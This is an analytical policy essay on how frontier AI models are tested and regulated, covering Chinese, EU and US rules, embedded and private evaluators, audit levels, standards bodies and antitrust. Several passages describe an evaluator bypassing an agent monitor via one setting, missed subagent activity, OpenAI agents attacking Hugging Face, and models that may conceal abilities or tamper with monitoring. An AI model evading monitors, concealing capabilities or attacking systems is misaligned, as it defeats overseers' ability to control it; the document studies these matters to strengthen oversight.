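China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, come closest to requiring permission. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this includes most chatbots open to the Chinese public. The provider carries out the assessment or hires someone else to do it, then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which forwards the application to the national office. Although this is formally a filing, a provider can't lawfully launch the service without completing it.

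*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, set out what to test. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 questions drawn from it at random. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

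These are pass marks, which the European and American laws lack. But they measure what a model will write, not whether it can break into a network. The document tells providers to pay attention to the possibility that people will use models to write malware, but it sets no test for this. A model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking, or fail because of its answers about politics while posing no cyber risk.

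Some Chinese experts want to go further. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report, written for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, does not represent any government's position.

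### The rest of the world mostly relies on self-assessment

Schwab and colleagues looked at the EU and 19 countries that host no frontier developer, including Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. They found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI across laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. The two groups overlap because some provisions offer a choice.

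Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those, Article 55 of the EU's Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. This does not quite match the paper's abstract, which states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The discrepancy may arise because South Korea's law applies to "AI business operators", which include both developers and the firms that use their models.

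Even documents that call for a test usually don't specify the benchmark, the threshold or what counts as failure. Independent checks tend to come from older rules for banks and data protection. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates advises financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Such a review could reveal weaknesses in a supplier's own security, but it wouldn't measure how well the supplier's model can hack other systems.

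A count of provisions is a rough measure of what happens in practice, because a sentence in a strategy paper counts as much as a law and countries that publish a lot of guidance dominate the totals. Guidance can also have more force than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Still, these figures give little support to the claim that compulsory outside testing is already normal.

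### Which regimes require what

In the table, a "test" means a test of the model, so Illinois's compliance audit does not count as an outside test.

| Regime | Disclosure | Test | Outside test | Permission | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, mainly to the AI Office | Yes, without a pass mark | No | No, but the Commission can order a withdrawal later | The AI Office has sent questions; the answers are not public |
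| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Yes, to the AI Office by release | Yes, including cyber offence | Yes, with two exceptions | No | Full reports go to the AI Office, and the public sees summaries at most |
| California SB 53 | Yes, to the public | Only what the developer's framework promises | No | No | Developers' frameworks and model reports; the state's first incident summary is due from January 2027 |
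| New York RAISE Act | Yes, to the public | Only what the developer's framework promises | No | No, but registration is compulsory | None yet; the state's first report is due from January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, to the public | Only what the developer's framework promises | No | No, but registration is compulsory | None yet; redacted audit reports should follow the first audits, which start in 2028 |
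| China's Interim Measures | Yes, to the regulator | Yes, mainly of content | Optional | In practice, yes | The regulator lists approved services, 346 of them by March 2025, but not their test results |

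## Who should carry out the tests?

Most of these laws leave developers to test their own models. The main alternatives are a government institute, a private third-party evaluator, and a team of outsiders who work inside the developer's offices. A well-funded government institute looks like the best of these for measuring how well a model can hack, but it is less suited to checking what goes on inside the company.

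| Tester | Skill | Access | Independence | Secrecy | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best | Complete | Very little | Nothing leaves the company, including bad results | Fastest | Mostly work it would do anyway |
| Government institute | Knows real attackers, but staffing varies a lot | Whatever the developer agrees to | Free of developers' money, exposed to politics | Can use classified information | Days or weeks | Taxpayers pay |
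| Private evaluator | Good, but there are few people | Often only what customers get | Needs developers' invitations, and sometimes their money | Contracts limit what it can publish | Weeks or months | Perhaps $300,000 and up |
| Assessors inside the developer | Much the same people, with more context | Close to an employee's, at best | As above, plus the risk of getting friendly | Sensitive material stays on site | Slow to set up, quick afterwards | Ties up staff for weeks or months |

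The developer has to test its own model, because outsiders are seldom present during training. But a bad result costs the developer money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites Boeing's 737 MAX disasters as a warning about self-certification, because commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. The dispute is therefore about who should check the developer's tests.

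### What an outsider needs

As of December 2025, most outside evaluators got the same access as ordinary customers, according to Brundage and colleagues. That is enough to find out what a customer can do with the product today. A serious cyber test needs a good deal more:

- A version without safeguards, since otherwise the tester can't tell a model that is bad at hacking from one that refuses to try.
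- Several versions of the model, generous usage limits, and the ability to switch filters on and off.
- The model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. This can help to show whether a model failed or held back. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), who tested for sabotage at UK AISI, could read all of it for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.
- Internal records, such as incident reports and the developer's own risk assessments.
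- Computing power, because a model may only succeed after an expensive run.
- Time with staff who can explain how the safeguards work.

Much of this is dangerous to hand over. Criminals would like to steal a version without safeguards. Remote testers usually need login credentials that work over the internet, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that an attacker who obtained them could potentially copy the weights, remove safety controls or plant a backdoor. The risk is greatest when the tester has access to the model's inner workings.

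Trade secrets can leak too. An evaluator may overhear a conversation about the next model and later join or audit a competitor. US export controls may also bar some foreign evaluators from seeing certain information.

Other industries have ways to limit the risk of sharing secrets with outsiders. Companies planning a merger put sensitive files in a "clean room", an isolated space from which readers can't take anything. A developer can likewise give evaluators its own laptops, log what they do and make them wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that, under strict enough terms, evaluators could be less of a risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. A more technical option is a secure enclave, hardware that lets each side run its part of a test without seeing the other's secrets. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI,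 but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed plan for private testing. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, and to examine the whole company rather than one model. An internal version with wider permissions can fail tests that the flagship product passes. A company can also protect its public service well but its weights badly, and anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the service's safeguards.

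They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Length | Evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Remote access to several versions, with filters on and off; the model's reasoning; some internal documents and interviews | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
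| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; the right to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
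| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; surprise inspections by several separately chosen teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The auditor's work also changes between levels. At level 1, the auditor runs its own tests but trusts most of what the company says. At level 2, it repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether it gets the same results, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers get. Level 4 is meant for a reader who assumes the company is cheating, such as a government verifying a treaty with a rival.

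Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They considered level 1 achievable immediately, expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026, and guessed 2027 for levels 3 and 4 if heavy investment started soon. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first level 1 audits. METR, a non-profit evaluator, read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and gave its opinion of the argument.

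A level 1 audit is much better at showing that a model poses a cyber risk than at showing that it is safe, because the audit can't rule out that the auditor failed to elicit some of the model's capabilities. A developer that wants to advertise a clean result should therefore have to pay for a level 2 audit.

The plan gives most of the auditing to private organisations, supervised by governments. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with new models, and they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. Many of them work for organisations that would get this business, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may be a little too pessimistic about the public sector. UK AISI is a good counterexample. They themselves report that it has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, compared with roughly 21–50 people at METR and 15–20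 at Apollo in late 2025. Their doubts apply much better to CAISI, which has $10 million.

### Testing from the inside

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Charnock and colleagues argued for this approach in September 2026 and described two early trials.

In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, so the monitors would probably never check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The exercise also revealed that the monitoring missed the work of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours.

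The second trial followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information other than an agreed description of the terms.

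METR reported on a third exercise in October. One of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

These trials are decent evidence that insiders find problems, but they would be better evidence if a remote team had also been given the same three weeks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) still makes a strong argument about timing: the Hugging Face attack arose long before release, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

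However, the trials looked at whether a developer can see and control what its agents are doing, not at how well a model can hack. UK AISI didn't need to embed staff at OpenAI to run GPT-6.2 Astra against a simulated network. A good system would have both outside testers and an embedded team. The embedded team is more useful for checking that the developer ran the tests it said it ran, that the filters in the product match the ones the testers attacked, and that a test agent can't escape the test environment.

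Charnock and colleagues want embedded teams to stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They also want the developer to name a senior employee responsible for its response, and serious unresolved problems to go to the board. They point to other industries with resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two at each plant, and a federal bank supervisor has a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. But those inspectors work for the government and have legal authority, whereas a developer can ask an AI evaluator to leave.

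### From pledge to pilot

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders this kind of access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, then set out what would make it credible. The signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and the same access as highly privileged staff. They also want each developer to host several organisations, so that readers can see where the evaluators disagree.

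Anthropic was the first to act. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it has started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. A consulting firm could easily fail the letter's test on other business, depending on what else it sells.

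OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the access much more restrictive than the "employee level" that Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but credits the company with voluntarily picking credible partners.

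Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, under the OpenAI pilot, Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This term deserves copying because if OpenAI withholds something important, readers can at least learn that there was a gap.

Six people is also a large share of an organisation that had perhaps 20 employees a year ago. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field, including the government institutes, has a few hundred full-time staff. If every developer wanted a permanent team, there would not be enough evaluators.

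### Research centres as a second opinion

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that federally funded research and development centres check the NSA's work on covered frontier models. These centres are outside organisations that work for government agencies under long-term contracts. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

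These centres already have cybersecurity experts, secure buildings and working relationships with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income and have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

Adding another assessor would take more time. Liu accepts this but thinks the burden is manageable because the contracts, buildings and staff are already in place. This addresses the concern about money better than the concern about time. The government gets a model for 30 days at most, so if a centre spends ten of them checking the NSA's work, the NSA has 20 left. It would be better for the centres to check the benchmark and threshold before any model arrives, which would use none of the 30 days and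 could catch the most damaging mistakes.

The centres are also more independent of developers than of the government. Under Liu's proposal, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. A centre that depends on defence contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong.

### Who picks the tester, and who pays?

A private evaluator usually works under a confidential contract negotiated with the developer. The developer can choose the evaluator, pay it, decide when it gets the model and influence what it publishes. Each of these can bias the result even if nobody lies. For example, a developer can pick the evaluator with the least demanding methods, or provide the model so late that the report comes out after launch.

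Refusing payment from developers only partly protects an evaluator's independence. Evaluators still need access to a developer's next model to do their work, so even a charity has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

Brundage and colleagues blame financial auditing failures such as Enron and Wirecard on auditors who got most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors often consider their independence in doubt when one client provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. AI evaluators would struggle to stay below that level. A firm that worked only for six frontier developers and charged each the same would get about 17% of its fees from each.

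There are several possible remedies, and they fix different problems.

Accreditation would keep out incompetent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect US auditors. The new body could withdraw an evaluator's credentials, so evaluators would have more to fear than losing a client. But the accounting profession has struggled with conflicts of interest and box-ticking even since that reform. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings is a smaller measure with better evidence behind it. It has improved results in financial auditing and would cost almost nothing.

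Assigning evaluators at random would stop developers from choosing the one they prefer. But evaluators specialise, so the draw would have to be limited to those qualified in cybersecurity. Otherwise, biologists might be sent to test a model's hacking abilities. If only two evaluators qualify, the developer will still get its favourite half the time, so random assignment will work better once more evaluators qualify.

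With pooled fees, developers would pay a levy to a regulator or an industry body, which would then hire the evaluators. Evaluators would no longer be paid directly by the companies they audit, though each developer would still control their access. Twenty level 2 audits at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 0.1% of the revenue of a single developer that earns $20 billion, so developers could afford the levy. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, since they lose money if an audit is too generous. They found little evidence on how well any of these arrangements work, so they recommend none of them yet, but they insist that the money for level 3 audits come from someone other than the company under audit.

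Publication rights are probably the best place to start, because a contract can grant them immediately. Some redaction is reasonable in cyber testing, where a report might describe an unpatched flaw, but it should not extend to findings that are merely embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues recommend against an exit clause that would let a developer block a report after seeing it. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would make favourable reports useless as evidence, since readers would never know how many unfavourable ones the developer had blocked.

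The last remedy is legal protection, or a "safe harbor", for researchers who test in good faith. Without it, a developer could suspend their accounts or sue them over a report that hurt its share price. A small evaluator might sensibly refuse to test the most dangerous models because of that risk. Developers could already promise in their contracts not to retaliate, and legislators could extend the protection to people without a contract. Even then, a developer could choose not to invite a critical evaluator back. Brundage and colleagues want to limit the protection to those who disclose flaws responsibly, and warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

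Developers also worry that a frank evaluation could be used against them in a lawsuit. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. A competitor that let no evaluators in would have no such report to disclose.

### Have outside testers changed a release?

Outside testers have changed how developers work. For example, Anthropic repaired its monitoring after METR's visit. Public cases of an appointed tester delaying or stopping a release are much harder to find. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model, though the company may have strengthened the safeguards first. Anthropic itself decided to restrict Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 came off the market because of a finding by Amazon.

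This may understate what testers achieve. Much of their feedback is private, and a developer that fixes a problem before launch has little reason to publicize it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) nevertheless raises the right concern, that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Developers could easily show how much influence the findings have by listing, in the report they publish with each new model, what every outside tester found and what they changed as a result.

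## Who should write the test standards?

An outside tester can report what a model did, but judging whether the result is acceptable requires a standard. "Standard" can mean a method of measurement, a threshold of acceptable risk or a list of required practices, and no single body is suited to writing all three. Technical bodies can write the methods, but elected governments should set the thresholds, because a threshold determines how much danger other people have to live with.

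### Measuring a risk and accepting it

A method of measurement is a procedure for scoring a model. For example, testers might run a model ten times against UK AISI's simulated company network, allow 100 million tokens per run, and report how often it takes over the network. A threshold is the score above which a model is considered too dangerous, such as three takeovers in ten runs. A required practice is something the developer must do whatever the score, such as hiring outside testers or reporting a break-in within 72 hours.

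Experts can settle most arguments about methods by checking which method works better. If two laboratories follow the same procedure on the same model and get very different results, the procedure needs to be improved. Experts must still use some judgement, since the right token budget depends on how rich an attacker they are worried about. But people who disagree about whether to release a model can still agree on how to count its successes.

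Thresholds are different because they depend on which harms society is willing to accept. If everyone agreed that releasing a model would cause 20 more successful attacks on hospitals next year and prevent 50 on banks, a security expert would be no better qualified than a nurse to judge whether that was a good trade. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, concludes that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, with researchers informing the decision. The committee lists the lack of definitions of acceptable harm first among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

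Currently, the NSA director sets the classified US threshold for covered frontier models, and under the EU Code of Practice each signatory writes its own criteria.

Deciding which practices to require is partly a technical question and partly a political one. Experts can find out whether a kind of monitoring catches misuse, but whether every developer should have to pay for it is political.

### The candidates

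| Author | How it makes a rule | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Elected members vote on a text | Thresholds, and practices that must bind everyone | Changing a number takes another vote |
| Technical agency, such as NIST | Staff publish drafts, take comments and revise | Methods | Usually can't enforce anything |
| Formal standards body | Experts draft, then members comment and vote | Practices that change slowly | Takes years |
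| Industry group, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Member companies agree on a text | Early drafts based on inside knowledge | Members write rules for themselves |
| Government institute, such as UK AISI | Researchers propose, and developers adopt what they like | Methods | Developers can ignore it |

The main formal bodies are ISO and IEC, which work worldwide, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which write European standards. National standards organisations cast most of the votes in these bodies, though companies can join ETSI directly.

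Several of these groups may work on a good standard in turn. In 2025, for instance, ETSI turned a British government code of practice on protecting AI systems from attack into a technical specification. UK AISI seems to have a similar route in mind. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it wants to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

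UK AISI also belongs to a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU, which finished its first guidance on evaluation in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Writing such guidance is a sensible job for the network, because a shared method would let countries use each other's results even if they set different limits on acceptable risk.

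In the US, Senator Mark Warner has proposed dividing the work between Congress and NIST. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes his bill, S.5061, which covers models that perform highly on tasks posing serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A board based at NIST would write the tests that apply this definition and reassess them periodically. This division is nearly right, but "highly" and "serious" are so vague that the board would largely set the threshold itself. The bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

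### How long does a formal standard take?

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's high-risk rules by 30 April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the first draft standard did not reach public consultation until 30 October 2025, 29 months after the request. Members still had to comment on that draft, which covered how a company should manage quality, and the drafters had to revise it. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

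Models change much faster than that. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete by themselves doubles every eight months. At that rate, it would grow about twelvefold in 29 months. Between April and December 2026, the institute published test results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, about one new model every seven weeks.

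This comparison is a little unfair. Like a quality-management standard, a good standard for test reports wouldn't have to change with every model. It could specify what every test report must disclose and leave the choice of simulated network to a body that can replace the network in weeks.

Another risk is writing the standards too soon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that existing risk-management standards were meant for narrower AI systems, that there is no stable scientific consensus on frontier models, and that new safety practices often fit badly with established frameworks. A committee might therefore spend three years agreeing to formalise current methods that turn out to be wrong.

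### Hassabis's plan

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wants a new body that could move faster. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, he proposes that the US model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST, describe FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry also partly runs the body that makes and enforces its rules.

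Hassabis's essay covers these points:

- Membership would depend on capability. A developer would count as a "Frontier Lab" if its model passed benchmark scores set by the body, whatever its country and whether or not the weights were open. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.
- Most of the money would probably come from industry. It would have to be enough to hire excellent researchers and pay for large-scale testing.
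- The board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives.
- Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.
- The federal government would oversee the body. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security.

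Hassabis wants the body to update its tests perhaps quarterly, and eventually to write secret ones so that developers can't train for them. These are good ideas, and industry money could pay for far more testing than CAISI can afford.

But he doesn't say which agency would supervise the body, who would appoint the board, or how many seats the developers would get. He also doesn't reserve any seats for the hospitals and utilities that attackers might target. The bigger problem is that the body would both write the test and set the pass mark. Once passing became compulsory, a developer-funded organisation would decide how much risk everyone else had to accept, unless the supervising agency made that decision.

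Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have his proposed watchdog running before the end of the year. The administration was soon considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Work on a partnership with government then stalled, and Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning their own body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

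*谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the new authority would start by early 2027 and operate without government supervision. It would turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices, set qualifications for auditors and write rules for reporting incidents. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about running it.

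This version leaves out the SEC's role in the FINRA model. President Trump seems comfortable with that omission. When he announced the White House accord, he told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

### How well has FINRA worked?

FINRA has power over its members. US law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join, so a firm can't escape the rules by resigning. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more, its largest penalty at the time. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals and inspects its work.

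FINRA has also missed some large frauds. A committee of its own board found in 2009 that staff had received warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Government supervision didn't protect the investors either, even though SEC examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997. A 1996 case is more worrying for anyone who fears industry capture. The SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, NASD, for failing to police dealers who had coordinated their price quotes at customers' expense.

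*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. This suggests that FINRA often leaves offenders in the business. The study doesn't measure how much worse misconduct would have been without FINRA, however, and it was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' records.

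Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026) that self-regulatory organisations can do a limited job but are no substitute for public oversight. That seems right, and AI would be harder to self-regulate than brokerage. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. An AI body might have only six members, and one large developer could cripple it by leaving unless the law made membership compulsory.

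Courts may also limit what such a body can do. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision. A private body might likewise need government review before it could keep a model off the market.

Supervision also takes time. The SEC can spend up to 240 days reviewing a disputed FINRA rule, but Hassabis wants new tests about every three months. The supervisor would therefore have to approve the threshold and the procedure for choosing tests, and leave the individual tests to the body's staff.

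### Could private regulators compete?

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that government decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and government would check their results and could take away their licences.

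This keeps the threshold under public control while letting specialists write the methods and practices. It also gives someone an incentive to invent better tests, an incentive that a legislature lacks.

One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. The official US inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

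Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by revoking the licence of any regulator that lets its clients miss the target. That depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. It could do this fairly well for frequent events such as car crashes. But catastrophic cyberattacks are rare and hard to trace to a model, so a lax regulator could appear effective for years.

A target that officials can measure before anyone gets hurt would help. For instance, the government could require that breaking a model's safeguards cost a skilled team at least $100,000, and pay its own testers to check. FAR.AI broke two leading models' safeguards for under $300 each in July, so officials could easily spot a regulator that approved safeguards that weak. Even then, a private regulator would have only a handful of developers as possible clients, so losing one would be painful.

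### Who is missing from the table?

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has given more than $10 million to research on security and testing and has a policy against lobbying, according to Meserole. These companies know a lot that outsiders don't, and by November the Forum had produced a scale for jailbreaks while governments had not. But its members include no hospitals, water utilities, volunteer maintainers of open-source software or Chinese developers.

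If developers capture the standard-setting process, they might choose an easy test that all their models pass, or one so expensive that a startup can't afford it. The expensive test would look responsible while keeping out competitors.

Formal standards bodies are more open in principle, but taking part requires years of meetings, which large companies can pay staff to attend. The EU funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups in European standards work. These organisations can argue their case, but the national members vote. For cyber tests, a government could similarly pay hospital security staff and software maintainers to take part, and also give them votes on required practices, since they would have to deal with the results.

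### When may competitors agree?

US antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who prove they were harmed can collect three times their losses. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers may struggle to prove their case, because executives can favour a slowdown without having agreed to anything with each other.

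Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

Some evidence supports Altman. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about threats and vulnerabilities under a common agreement. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. But Meserole has asked Congress for clearer guidance about what security information companies may share. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Lawfare has published a similar argument for safe harbours.

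How much antitrust protection developers need depends on what they want to agree on. If they only share a testing method, each company can still decide when to release its model. If they also agree not to release any model that scores above a certain level on the test, they are agreeing to limit what they sell, however good their reasons. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work.

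*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports antitrust experts' views on developers that agree to slow or coordinate releases. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One expert said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Another thought that a standard-setting organisation could work under existing law. The Chamber gives no names or numbers, so the replies are more useful for their arguments than as a poll.

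Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. These would help, but they don't bind private plaintiffs, so a letter wouldn't have stopped the subscribers from suing. A 2004 law goes a bit further by limiting a standards organisation's liability to ordinary damages instead of triple ones, provided that it notifies the agencies of its work and its process is open, balanced and allows appeals. The law doesn't protect the companies taking part, and a group of three developers might not qualify.

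The agencies could start with the new guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they are drafting, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They withdrew the previous guidelines, which dated from 2000, in December 2024. A paragraph confirming that competitors may agree on how to test a model would remove much of the uncertainty without allowing them to agree to delay releases.

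A waiver looks politically difficult. Senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations (Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the companies sought what Law360 describes as a broad exemption, and the administration has called their request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

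The White House accord, signed eleven days after the subscribers sued, commits six companies to meet regularly to set safety standards, as Mascellino reports. A president's approval doesn't exempt an agreement from antitrust law, though active supervision by an agency with legal authority sometimes can. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. A supervised AI body could therefore set a common release threshold with much less legal risk than the private authority the three developers are planning. But investors had paid those fixed commissions for decades, so the supervisor would need to check that a threshold did more than protect the companies that wrote it.

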